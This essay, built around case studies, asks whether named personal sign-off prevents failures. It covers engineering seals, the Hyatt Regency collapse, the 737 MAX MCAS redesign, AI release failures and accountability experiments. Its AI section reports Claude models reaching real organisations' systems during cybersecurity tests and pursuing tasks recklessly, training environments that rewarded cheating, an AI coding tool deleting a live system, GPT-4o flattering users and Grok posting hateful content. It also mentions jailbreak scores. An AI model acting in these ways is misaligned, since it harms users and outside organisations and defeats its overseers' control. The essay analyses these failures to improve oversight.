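The examinations come from NCEES, the national council of licensing boards, which also writes the *Model Law* (2023) for states to adapt. The 1999 edition listed penalties from a reprimand to the loss of a licence.

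The right to refuse depends on the other items in the table. An employer who replaces an engineer for refusing to seal a drawing has to find another engineer willing to risk a licence. If the shop's manager refuses to sign, the sales director can ask a colleague, who doesn't risk a licence by signing.

### The Hyatt Regency walkways

On 17 July 1981 two suspended walkways fell into the crowded lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City. The collapse killed 114 people and injured at least 186, according to the Missouri Court of Appeals' *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors* (1988).

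In the original design, long steel rods ran from the ceiling through the fourth-floor walkway to the second-floor walkway below it. Each walkway rested on its own connections to the rods. The steel fabricator proposed replacing each long rod with two shorter ones, one from the ceiling to the upper walkway and the other from the upper walkway to the lower one.

The total weight on the ceiling stayed the same, but the lower walkway now hung from the upper one. If each walkway put a load P on a connection, the load on the upper connection rose from P to 2P. The engineers' firm approved the fabricator's drawings without working this out.

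Federal investigators estimated that even the original connection would have had only about 60% of the strength the building code required. The change roughly halved that figure. Recalculating the connection's strength would therefore have revealed both the original mistake and the new one, which is a good reason to recheck old evidence even when a change looks small.

Missouri's licensing board began proceedings in 1984 against two engineers, Daniel Duncan and Jack Gillum, and their firm. STRUCTURE magazine's *The Hyatt Regency Disaster Revisited* reports that a tribunal found all three grossly negligent after a 27-day hearing. They lost their licences, and their appeal failed. The seal made it possible to identify who was responsible for the design, but the risk of losing a licence had not led anyone to check the connection.

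### Licensing software and AI engineers

NCEES introduced a licensing examination in software engineering in 2013 and dropped it in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it. Few employers asked for the licence, so engineers had little reason to get one.

The main argument for licensing AI engineers is that it would give them a reason from outside the company to refuse to sign. A developer's test engineer who was asked to sign for a test that never ran could tell a manager that signing would end the engineer's career. Future employers could also see a licensing board's findings against a careless engineer, whereas a company may keep its reasons for a dismissal private.

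Opponents of licensing doubt that the field has enough settled knowledge to test applicants on. In 1999 the Association for Computing Machinery, a society of computing professionals, opposed licensing software engineers because it considered this premature and unlikely to make software more reliable. The objection is stronger for AI, because engineers can calculate the load on a steel connection but have no comparable method for predicting what a new model will do. Responsible charge is also difficult to assign when different companies supply the model, the tools and the instructions. A licence might then lead customers to trust a signature more than the evidence justifies.

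A licence limited to testing avoids some of these problems. An engineer can supervise a test from start to finish and vouch that the report includes every failure. The owners would still decide whether the results are good enough.

Most states exempt many engineers who design products inside manufacturing companies from the requirement to hold a license. Aircraft makers rely mainly on a regulator's approval of the design.

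### How aviation classifies a change

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues a type certificate when it finds that an aircraft's design meets its safety regulations. A later change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, strength, reliability or anything else that affects whether the aircraft is fit to fly. All other changes are major and need closer examination. If a change is so extensive that the FAA would have to investigate almost the whole design again, the manufacturer needs a new type certificate.

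For other changes, the manufacturer has to know which year's regulations apply. Under the Changed Product Rule, described in the FAA's *Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee Charter* (2026), a change and the areas it affects must meet the latest requirements unless an exception applies. The manufacturer may use older requirements in any of these cases:

- The change is not significant.
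- The change does not affect the area in question.
- Meeting the latest requirement would add little to safety or would be impractical.

The exceptions let a manufacturer improve an engine without redesigning the whole aircraft, but they also let old design choices remain in use for decades. The FAA first certified the Boeing 737 in 1967, and the 737 MAX, approved in March 2017, was the twelfth model derived from it.

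After two MAX aircraft crashed, the FAA asked a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to review how it had certified the flight controls. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the Changed Product Rule. But the guidance on when a change requires a new certificate concentrated on large structural changes and did not count new software, or a new role for the pilots, as substantial.

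The rule also focused reviews on the parts a change affects rather than the unchanged parts the change depends on. The MAX kept the previous 737's angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Because the new flight software didn't alter the sensors, the review of the change didn't cover them, even though a false reading could activate the software. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended adding "areas affecting a change" to the process.

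### Boeing employees who acted for the FAA

The FAA lets some manufacturers' employees approve documents and test results on its behalf. The Joint Authorities Technical Review counted about 1,500 people in Boeing's organisation for this work and 45, including 24 engineers, in the FAA office that oversaw it.

The FAA at first delegated acceptance of about 40% of the MAX's certification plans. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, or 87%, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

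Regulators around the world delegate such work, partly because manufacturers employ the people who know the design best. The Joint Authorities Technical Review thought extensive delegation could be safe if the regulator stayed involved, but it found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees doing the FAA's work. An employee with a concern was supposed to try to resolve it inside Boeing's organisation before involving the FAA's experts.

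### How MCAS gained authority

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled in some steep manoeuvres, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS pushed it down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

On 30 March 2016, a year before certification, Boeing's managers approved a redesign because test pilots had found that the aircraft handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds. The limits in the table come from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, and the speed of movement, 0.27 degrees a second, comes from the Joint Authorities Technical Review.

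| | Before the redesign | After the redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Furthest MCAS could move the stabiliser | 0.6 degrees | 2.5 degrees |
| When it could act | At higher speeds, in unusual manoeuvres | At lower speeds too |
| Readings that could set it off | A high angle from one angle-of-attack sensor, together with a high G-force (as in a tight turn) | A high angle from one angle-of-attack sensor, with no high G-force needed at low speeds |
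| Time to reach the limit | 0.6 ÷ 0.27 ≈ 2.2 seconds | 2.5 ÷ 0.27 ≈ 9.3 seconds |

The limit rose just over fourfold, and MCAS could also act again after it had stopped. Boeing assumed that a pilot would correct an unintended activation within four seconds, by which time the stabiliser would have moved about 1.1 degrees. If the pilot took longer, the stabiliser could keep moving for another five seconds before reaching the new limit.

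Boeing had reason to doubt the four-second assumption. In 2012 one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic". The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no sign that Boeing had told the FAA about the test.

The assumption also determined how reliable the system had to be. Boeing classed an unintended activation as "hazardous", one level below "catastrophic", so the probability had to be no more than one in ten million. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, Boeing's calculation included a one-in-a-thousand chance that the aircraft would be in the relevant flight conditions:

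10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷

The system itself could therefore fail as often as once in 10,000. The review team thought Boeing had taken the one-in-a-thousand figure from guidance meant for choosing flight tests. FAA guidance also said the failure of a single component should not cause a catastrophe. If Boeing had assumed a slower pilot and classed the failure as catastrophic, it would have found it very hard to justify a system that relied on one sensor.

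In December 2015, a Boeing engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. After a June 2016 test flight in which MCAS worked against the pilot, engineers discussed false readings and decided there was "no need to redesign". Boeing had first used MCAS on a tanker aircraft, where the software took readings from at least two sensors and could act only once per activation. That experience, like earlier experience with the Nimrod, was a poor guide to the changed system.

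### What the approvers knew

Boeing's chief project engineer, Michael Teal, was one of the two senior managers who approved the redesign. He later told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that when he signed off on MCAS, he hadn't known that it relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a slow response could be catastrophic. No engineers reported directly to him. Teal was a named, senior approver with an engineering background, but his approval could not correct problems that nobody had told him about.

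The FAA's understanding of MCAS was also out of date. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had not updated the certification plans or the preliminary safety assessment to describe the wider use of MCAS at low speeds. Boeing told the House committee that it had informed the FAA of the changes many times and that FAA staff had seen the new version on test flights.

Both accounts can be true. The transport department's inspector general found that FAA flight-test staff knew about the change, while key certification engineers and the people who set pilot training requirements said they did not, according to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data* (2020). The Columbian's *Inspector General report details how Boeing played down MCAS* reports that the FAA first did its own detailed analysis of MCAS in January 2019.

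On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor reading made MCAS push down the nose of Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, more than 20 times. The plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 a second MAX, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, crashed after another false reading, killing 157.

### Which trigger would have caught the change

A rule based on structural change would have missed the MCAS redesign, because Boeing changed only software. A rule based on the manufacturer's own rating of the danger would probably have missed it too, because Boeing assumed in its rating that pilots would react quickly. Even a rule based on new functions might have failed. In 2013 Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might bring "greater certification and training impact".

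A trigger based on authority would have worked better. It would require a new safety assessment whenever software gained the power to move a control further, more often or in more conditions without a pilot's command. The redesign met two of these criteria, because it raised the limit on how far the software could move the control and extended the range of speeds at which it could do so. The Joint Authorities Technical Review similarly recommended that manufacturers report any functional change as early as possible, whatever their first estimate of the hazard.

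The new assessment would also have to cover the sensors and the assumption about pilots, and someone independent would have to read it. In November 2016 Boeing sent the FAA a safety analysis of the stabiliser system. The FAA had planned to approve the analysis itself, but the next month it delegated the approval to Boeing. With the same shortage of staff, a better trigger for a new assessment might have produced another document for Boeing to approve. The review team nevertheless believed that closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

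### The prosecution and the new law

Hours after the redesign meeting, Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, asked an FAA official for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The official agreed, unaware of the redesign. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure could not determine whether Forkner knew about it.

In 2021 federal prosecutors charged Forkner with deceiving the FAA and defrauding airlines. He was the only person they prosecuted over the MAX, and a jury in Texas acquitted him in March 2022. He had not designed MCAS or approved its extra authority.

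Congress had already changed the law with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about systems that can alter an airliner's flight path without a pilot's command, and about changes to those systems during development. The FAA must approve the employees a manufacturer selects to act on the agency's behalf, and the manufacturer's supervisors may not interfere with those employees' work.

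Revision of the Changed Product Rule has been slower. The Act required the FAA to reconsider the rule, and an advisory committee was still doing so in 2026 under the FAA charter. *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, the Department of Transportation OIG's audit of the MAX's certification, also recommended updating the rule, and that recommendation remains open.

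In June, the FAA proposed to speed up aircraft certification by bringing American requirements closer to Europe's (Shepardson, 2026, *FAA proposes to speed new commercial aircraft certifications*). The Department of Transportation says the proposal would reduce the number of exemptions and special conditions while maintaining or improving safety. Up-to-date regulations could make some special conditions unnecessary, but they won't help if a manufacturer understates how powerful a system is.

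### How far the comparison with AI holds

Like the refund agent after its limit rises from $50 to $500, MCAS kept its name and purpose but became able to do more damage before anyone stopped it. Approval in both cases also depends on people noticing a mistake in time. The shop's staff cut off the agent within four minutes in a drill, but they knew the drill was coming, so the shop would learn more from an unannounced one. The Joint Authorities Technical Review made the same point about test pilots, who know which fault to expect, unlike airline pilots on an ordinary flight.

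Aviation has agreed-upon regulations and target failure rates that AI lacks. Nobody could show by testing alone that an AI agent fails at most once in ten million trials, because being 95% confident would take about 30 million trials without a failure. Aircraft engineers can't run that many flights either, so they calculate the failure rate of a system from the failure rates of its parts. If two sensors each fail once in 10,000 flights and fail independently, both will fail on the same flight about once in 100 million flights.

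The shop can't do the same by having two copies of its model check each receipt, because a forgery that gets past one copy will probably get past the other. A model also has no single setting for its abilities comparable to the 2.5-degree limit on MCAS. With a rule about authority, the shop can tell when someone raises the refund limit, but a developer needs tests to find out what a new model can do.

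## AI updates that went out after inadequate review

Boeing's chief project engineer approved MCAS without knowing that it relied on one sensor. AI companies have also released changes that nobody fully understood, and at least one company released a change despite reviewers' doubts. Much of what follows comes from the companies themselves, which know the most about what happened but also have reputations to protect.

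### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model far more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

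The update combined several changes, including fresher data, a different use of memory and a new reward signal, which added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the scores the model learns from in reinforcement learning. People often give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

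OpenAI reviewed the update in several ways before launch:

| Review | What it showed |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good results, but no launch test measured flattery |
| Hands-on testing by expert staff | Some testers said the model "felt" slightly off |
| Safety tests that could block a launch | These mostly looked for harm by malicious users |
| A trial with a small number of users | The users seemed to like the new version |

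The company then launched the update because its scores were good, although a few experts felt uneasy about it. It has since called this "the wrong call". The trial was weaker evidence than it looked, because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it had just trained the model to earn better ratings. A good result could mean that the model had become more helpful or only that it had become better at getting approval.

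Accounts differ on how clearly the testers had warned the company. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged flattery during hands-on testing, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. A New York Times investigation, which The Decoder summarises, found that the team responsible for the model's tone had called this version too "sycophantic" and warned against releasing it. Management approved it because users in the trial came back more often. If the Times is right, the approvers overrode a specific warning and not just a vague feeling, but on either account the people who knew most about the model's behaviour could not stop the launch.

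By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. The Decoder reports that the restored version was also prone to flattery, so going back to the last approved model didn't fully solve the problem.

OpenAI then changed its launch rules. It promised to explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch and to let problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality block a release. It also committed to blocking a launch if testers have concerns, even when user trials look good. Other changes were tests for flattery and, in some cases, an early trial for users who volunteer to give feedback.

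The new rules give the testers' doubts more weight, but OpenAI didn't say who would give the explicit approval or how serious a doubt had to be. A capability threshold would not have helped, because the problem was the model's manner. OpenAI didn't announce the update in advance because it had expected the changes to be subtle, but it now says there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch".

### Grok's instructions

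In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, promoted theories about a "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives along with a user's message. The company had a review process for such changes, but it "was circumvented in this incident", according to a statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February (The Decoder, 2025).

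xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review, and set up a monitoring team that would work around the clock, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. Requiring a second signature would have done little in May if an employee could still skip the whole process. The software that runs Grok would have to reject any prompt that lacked a recorded approval.

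At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated code that feeds into its chatbot Grok, and the update restored a set of old instructions. Grok then posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that the update was live for 16 hours, until about 3 p.m. the next day, although xAI had noticed the posts that morning.

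xAI found the cause by experimenting with the instructions to see which ones produced the behaviour. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), the company blamed three lines. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Another told it to understand the tone of the post it was answering and reflect that tone in its reply. The second line could pass for a harmless note on style, much like the refund agent's new greeting. But when a post was hateful, the line led Grok to reply in kind. Engineers could have discovered this before the release by giving Grok a few hateful posts to answer.

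An edit that xAI made to Grok's published instructions over the 4 July holiday weekend may also have contributed. It told Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims, according to *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025). Czopek thinks the instructions and the material Grok learns from probably both played a part. Outsiders could notice the edit because xAI had published the prompt, but a published file doesn't show instructions that other code adds afterwards. To catch those, a company has to compare the complete text that reaches the model with the text it last approved.

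After the July incident, xAI removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new prompt. It is unclear who, if anyone, reviewed the faulty update. The *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), posted on Senator John Hickenlooper's website, asked the company which checks it had added since May and whether it had followed a different process for its July release.

### GPT-4.1 and the missing system card

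On 14 April 2025, ten days before the flattery update, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. A spokesperson said there would not be one because GPT-4.1 "is not a frontier model", according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025). OpenAI also said GPT-4.1 beat some of its existing models on certain tests, particularly in programming.

Some AI researchers accused OpenAI of lowering its standards of transparency. According to *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT*, the company replied that GPT-4.1 didn't need the safety reporting that more capable models do, because it introduced no new modalities (kinds of input or output, such as sound) and no new ways of interacting with it.

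A missing card doesn't prove that OpenAI skipped the tests. VentureBeat reported several safety scores when GPT-4.1 reached ChatGPT in May. The model scored 0.96 on human-written jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get a model to break its rules. It scored 0.23 on StrongReject, an academic jailbreak test, behind GPT-4o-mini and o3. It scored 0.71 on following the system's instructions when a user's message conflicted with them.

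Those scores would have been useful a month earlier, when OpenAI offered GPT-4.1 only to software developers, who were building products on it. A shop that wanted the model for its refund agent would have wanted to know how it handled a customer who told it to ignore the refund rules.

OpenAI and a deployer need a system card for different reasons. OpenAI wanted to know whether GPT-4.1 was advanced enough to bring new severe risks, and it may well not have been. A deployer would want to know whether the model behaves differently from the one it tested, which could be true of any new model, even a weaker one. It also matters that OpenAI itself decided whether the model it was releasing counted as frontier.

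OpenAI later took an intermediate approach with GPT-5.1, publishing an addendum to an existing card with updated safety scores for the new versions. By then it had added tests for mental health and unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT, which cover some of the harms that its launch tests in April had left out. An addendum takes little enough work that a company can publish one for every new version without first deciding whether the model is a frontier model.

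### Anthropic's tests on the open internet

In July 2026 Anthropic discovered that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were supposed to attack simulated targets, and the test instructions said they had no internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that a misconfiguration in an outside partner's test environment had given the models internet access.

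Neither Anthropic nor the partner knew about the connection. Anthropic acknowledges that carefully checking every route to the internet before testing, and monitoring the tests live, would have helped reveal the problem sooner. It looked for such problems only after OpenAI disclosed that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and reported three incidents, but the search had missed some runs. In August it found a fourth incident, from January, so the earliest known case had gone unnoticed for about seven months. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed anything either.

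Requiring a new approval after a change would not have helped here, because nobody knew that the environment differed from its description. Even a signed statement that the environment was sealed could have been honest but wrong. Someone had to test the connection shortly before each run. Anthropic now asks partners to do this, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Partners should also tell the model what it must not do, not just that it has no internet access, and use monitoring that can end a run if the model goes outside its limits.

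Anthropic at first attributed the incidents mainly to operational failure, because the models had said they believed everything was simulated. In September it decided it had relied too heavily on those statements. Its longer investigation found that the models had tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real, and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic's pre-release checks had not revealed misbehaviour this serious. None of them had combined a task that had no permitted solution with mixed evidence about whether the environment was real.

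Anthropic believes a properly sealed environment would have prevented all four incidents, but the models' tendencies are still a problem wherever the seal fails. In a simulated repeat of the case that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic is unsure how well the simulation predicts real behaviour.

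Anthropic also described a failure of human review in its training environments, the practice tasks models learn from. Some of them had flaws that rewarded cheating. In April 2026 the company froze all changes to its environments for about a month, flagged more than 10% of them, and required a new certification for each repaired one before it could return to training. It found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed automated monitors' warnings as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in use longer. Anthropic suspects that such flaws may have contributed to the incidents, and it is tightening the grounds on which a reviewer can dismiss a warning.

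### Did Amazon require senior approval?

In March 2026, after a series of outages on its shopping website, Amazon said that only one of the incidents had involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon nevertheless said the cause was unrelated to AI and blamed its own systems for letting one team's mistake spread too far. It also said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code, and denied reports of new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools.

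Those reports began with the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*. The newspaper had seen a briefing note in which Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, told staff that junior and mid-level engineers needed a more senior colleague to sign off AI-assisted changes. The note also listed such changes among the factors in a "trend of incidents". *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Amazon again denied requiring this sign-off.

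Later reporting complicates the denial. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites the Financial Times's finding that someone deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes from a document before the meeting, and a CNBC report that Treadwell planned "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop. NDTV then described a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 critical systems, based on a Business Insider report about internal documents. Engineers working on those systems had to document each change and get two reviews before deploying it.

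If the reset applied to all code, Amazon could have introduced the two-review rule and still truthfully denied having a special rule for AI. That wouldn't explain the line in Treadwell's note, which might describe a plan Amazon dropped or a practice in only part of the company. The published evidence doesn't show whether Amazon ever required senior approval for AI-assisted changes.

Such a rule might not have prevented the wiki incident. A senior engineer could have recognised the advice as outdated, or could have trusted the same page. The "AI-assisted" condition is also hard to enforce, because an engineer who asks a chatbot for advice and then types the command may not mention the chatbot. A rule based on how critical the system is would be easier to check. Amazon's own diagnosis suggests another remedy, which is to limit how much damage one mistaken command can do.

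A second reviewer might have helped more in an earlier outage at AWS, Amazon's cloud business. In December 2025, engineers let the AI coding tool Kiro change a live system, and it deleted and recreated part of that system. According to the Financial Times, this caused a 13-hour interruption to a tool that customers use to track costs. AWS then introduced "mandatory peer review for production access", though The Stack notes that AWS didn't specify who counted as a peer. Amazon denied that a second AI-related outage had affected AWS, and told GeekWire that the other event happened elsewhere in the company.

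### Which trigger fits each case

Even when a trigger makes someone review a change, that person may not recognise a problem or act on it. In the cases marked "Reviewed, still failed", people had already examined the model or the environment, so another signature based on the same evidence would probably have changed nothing.

| Case | Trigger that would have caught it | Had a review taken place? | What was needed |
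|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Any change in behaviour | Reviewed, still failed | A test for flattery, and testers whose doubts could block the launch |
| Grok, May 2025 | Any edit to the instructions | No, someone bypassed it | Software that rejects unapproved instructions |
| Grok, July 2025 | Any change in the full text the model receives | Unclear | A trial with hateful posts before release |
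| GPT-4.1, April 2025 | Any new model offered to customers | Unclear; no system card | Safety scores published at launch |
| Anthropic's test environment, 2026 | A connection check before every run | No adequate check | Proof that the environment was sealed |
| Claude Mythos 5 before release, 2026 | A new model | Reviewed, still failed | Tests with mixed signs of simulation and reality |
| Anthropic's training environments, 2026 | An automated warning, which already existed | Reviewed, still failed | Stricter grounds for dismissing warnings |
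| Amazon's shopping website, 2026 | Any change to a critical system | Unclear | A limit on the damage from one mistake |
| AWS, December 2025 | An AI tool gaining access to a live system | Apparently no compulsory second review | A second reviewer, or narrower permissions |

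## Whether a personal signature improves decisions

Several AI updates went wrong after people had reviewed them. Supporters of named sign-off could argue that the reviewers would have looked harder if one of them had been personally answerable for the result. The cleanest tests of this idea are experiments that randomly assign some people to answer for a decision and others not to. Most of these experiments use students and small stakes. Studies of real executives involve much higher stakes, but nearly all the executives had to sign, so there are few non-signers to compare them with.

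### Experiments on having to justify a decision

Psychologists use "accountability" to mean expecting to explain a judgement to someone else. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the research and found that accountability can reduce a bias, leave it alone or make it worse. It is most likely to produce careful, self-critical thinking under these conditions:

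- People learn that they will have to explain themselves before they form an opinion.
- They don't know what the audience thinks.
- The audience wants accuracy and asks how they reached the judgement, not just how it turned out.
- The audience is reasonably well informed and has a legitimate reason to ask.

In a 1983 experiment, Philip Tetlock tested whether it matters when people learn that they must justify a decision. Participants read the evidence in a murder case, and those who didn't expect to be questioned gave too much weight to whatever they read first. People who knew in advance that they would have to justify their verdict avoided this mistake, but those told only after reading the evidence did not, because by then they had a view to defend. A manager at the online shop who first hears on launch day that the refund agent needs a signature is in much the same position.

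People who know what their audience wants tend to move towards it. In *Do the Right Thing* (Brown, 1999), professional staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could lead them to stress whatever was acceptable to the people they felt they answered to, rather than the most accurate information. If the shop's manager reports to a sales director who has already announced the launch, having to answer for the decision gives the manager a reason to approve.

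Thinking harder can also make decisions worse. In a 1989 experiment by Tetlock and Richard Boettger, accountable people used more of the information they were given, including irrelevant information. A signer given 40 documents, only three of which matter, could easily do the same.

### Answering for the process or for the result

The shop could judge its signers by how they decided or by how the agent performed. Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw compared the two in a 1992 experiment on business decisions that had started to go badly. People who expected to be judged on results were more inclined to keep putting money into the failing choice than people who expected to be judged on how they decided. A bad result threatened the first group, and carrying on was one way to avoid admitting it.

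A later experiment found, by contrast, that accountable forecasters did better than unaccountable ones. Researchers randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to answer for their results, their reasoning, both or neither. Those who answered for results did better than those who answered for reasoning, and their lead grew over time. But those who answered for reasoning wrote explanations that helped other people forecast better.

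The forecasters answered many questions and learned how each one turned out, so they could find out which habits worked. A manager who approves one agent a year gets almost no such feedback. If one agent in ten has a serious fault, a manager who signs without reading will look competent nine times out of ten, and a careful manager may still be unlucky. It therefore makes more sense to judge rare approvals by what the signer checked than by how they turned out. California law applies a similar test by requiring engineers to be able to answer questions about the work they seal.

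### Accountability and trust in automation

A person who signs off on an AI agent often relies on software for evidence, such as a program that grades the test answers. Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, measured how far people trust automated aids when they shouldn't. Eighty students responded to 100 events in a simplified flying task. Half had a computer aid that prompted them, and they knew the aid could be wrong but their other instruments were always right.

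| | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, out of the six on which the aid stayed silent | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of six | 3.92 | Not applicable |
| Correct responses, out of 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The aid improved the overall score but made people much worse at catching what it missed. Almost a quarter of those who had it followed all six wrong instructions. Users relied on it even though they underestimated its reliability, putting it at about 81% on average when it was 94%. Warning people that the software makes mistakes therefore offers little protection.

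Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick then tested accountability as a remedy in a 2000 study. Students who had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of both kinds than students who did not. Accountability for other parts of the task didn't have the same benefit. A manager who answers mainly for launching on time may therefore check no more than one who answers for nothing.

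The result was weaker with professionals. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation bias*, had airline pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Making pilots accountable had no significant effect on performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to check the automation against other instruments and made fewer errors, but this is a correlation from a post hoc analysis. Conscientious pilots may both feel accountable and check their instruments, in which case having a careless pilot sign a form would change little. Working pilots may also already feel so responsible that an experimenter can't add much.

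Wilkins, in a thesis at Arizona State University, found surprisingly little research on how accountability works when people deal with automation. Participants in the experiments also had accurate instruments to check, which is a big advantage over real sign-off. The shop's engineers can regrade a sample of answers by hand, but nobody has an instrument that shows whether a new model is safe.

### Signing at the top of a form

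For about eight years, one of the best-known findings on signatures was that people are more honest if they sign a form before filling it in. *Signing at the Beginning Makes Ethics Salient and Decreases Dishonest Self-reports* (Shu, Mazar and colleagues, 2012) reported two laboratory experiments and one with an insurance company's customers. The proposed explanation was that signing first reminds people of their morals before they answer.

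*Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) failed to reproduce the earlier finding that people are more honest when they sign a form at the beginning rather than the end. It reported six larger studies in which people could earn more by exaggerating how well they had done. Five of the seven researchers had also written the original paper. The effects below are in standard deviations, which measure how much people ordinarily differ from one another.

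| Study | People | Reported effect of signing first |
|---|---|---|
| 2012, first laboratory experiment | 101 | Claims lower by 1.05 |
| 2012, second laboratory experiment | 60 | Claims lower by 0.53 |
| 2012, insurance customers | 13,488 | Under-reporting lower by 0.20 |
| 2020, five new experiments | 4,559 | No significant effect in any of them |
| 2020, repeat of the first laboratory experiment | 1,235 | No significant effect |

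The insurance data also looked wrong. Customers who signed at the top reported driving about 2,400 more miles than the others, which seemed honest because more miles can mean a higher premium. But before the experiment began, the two groups' average odometer readings differed by more than 15,000 miles. Random assignment of 13,000 customers should not produce a gap like that. In August 2021 the research blog Data Colada published evidence that someone had fabricated the data, and the journal retracted the paper on 13 September (Mazar, 2023, *Living #100*). By the time of the failed replications, other papers had cited the finding 345 times, and governments had worked to put it into practice.

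This doesn't prove that signatures are useless, because Kristal and colleagues compared signing first with signing last and explicitly made no claim about signing versus not signing at all. Two of the experiments included people who never signed and found no difference between them and people who signed at the end, but that is too little evidence to settle the question. In several other laboratory studies, people who made an honesty pledge before a task cheated less than people who made none. Pledges may work better because they require more than writing a name.

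These experiments are also about lying, so they are more relevant to the test engineer's attestation than to the manager's approval. A manager who approves a bad agent has usually overlooked something, and eliminating dishonesty wouldn't prevent that.

### Executives who certify company accounts

The largest real-world test of personal signatures began in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Under section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the chief executive and chief financial officer of every company listed in the United States must sign each annual and quarterly report. They certify that they have reviewed it, that to their knowledge it contains no material falsehood, and that they have evaluated the controls meant to bring problems to their attention. They also certify that they have told the auditors about serious weaknesses in financial controls and any fraud by managers.

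Under Section 906, an executive who certifies a report knowing that it doesn't comply faces up to 10 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. If the false certification is wilful, the maximums rise to 20 years and $5 million.

In June 2002, before the Act became law, the Securities and Exchange Commission ordered the heads of 947 large companies to swear to their recent accounts, most of them by 14 August. This gave researchers an unusual chance to study the effect. If investors found the oaths informative, share prices should have moved when companies swore or failed to swear.

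Utpal Bhattacharya, Peter Groznik and Bruce Haslem looked for such movements and found essentially none, whether or not a company had certified. In a 2006 study, Hsihui Chang and colleagues found that the shares of companies that certified rose. Beverly Hirtle also found gains in a study of 42 bank holding companies, and the gains were larger at banks whose finances were harder for outsiders to read. The results may differ partly because the studies examined different companies. Investors could learn something from an oath about an opaque bank but nothing from one about a company whose accounts they already trusted.

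Even a clear rise in share prices would show only that investors believed the accounts more, which is indirect evidence that executives had checked them more carefully. The 2002 oaths also covered reports that companies had already filed, so they could not change how anyone prepared those reports, though an executive could still correct one.

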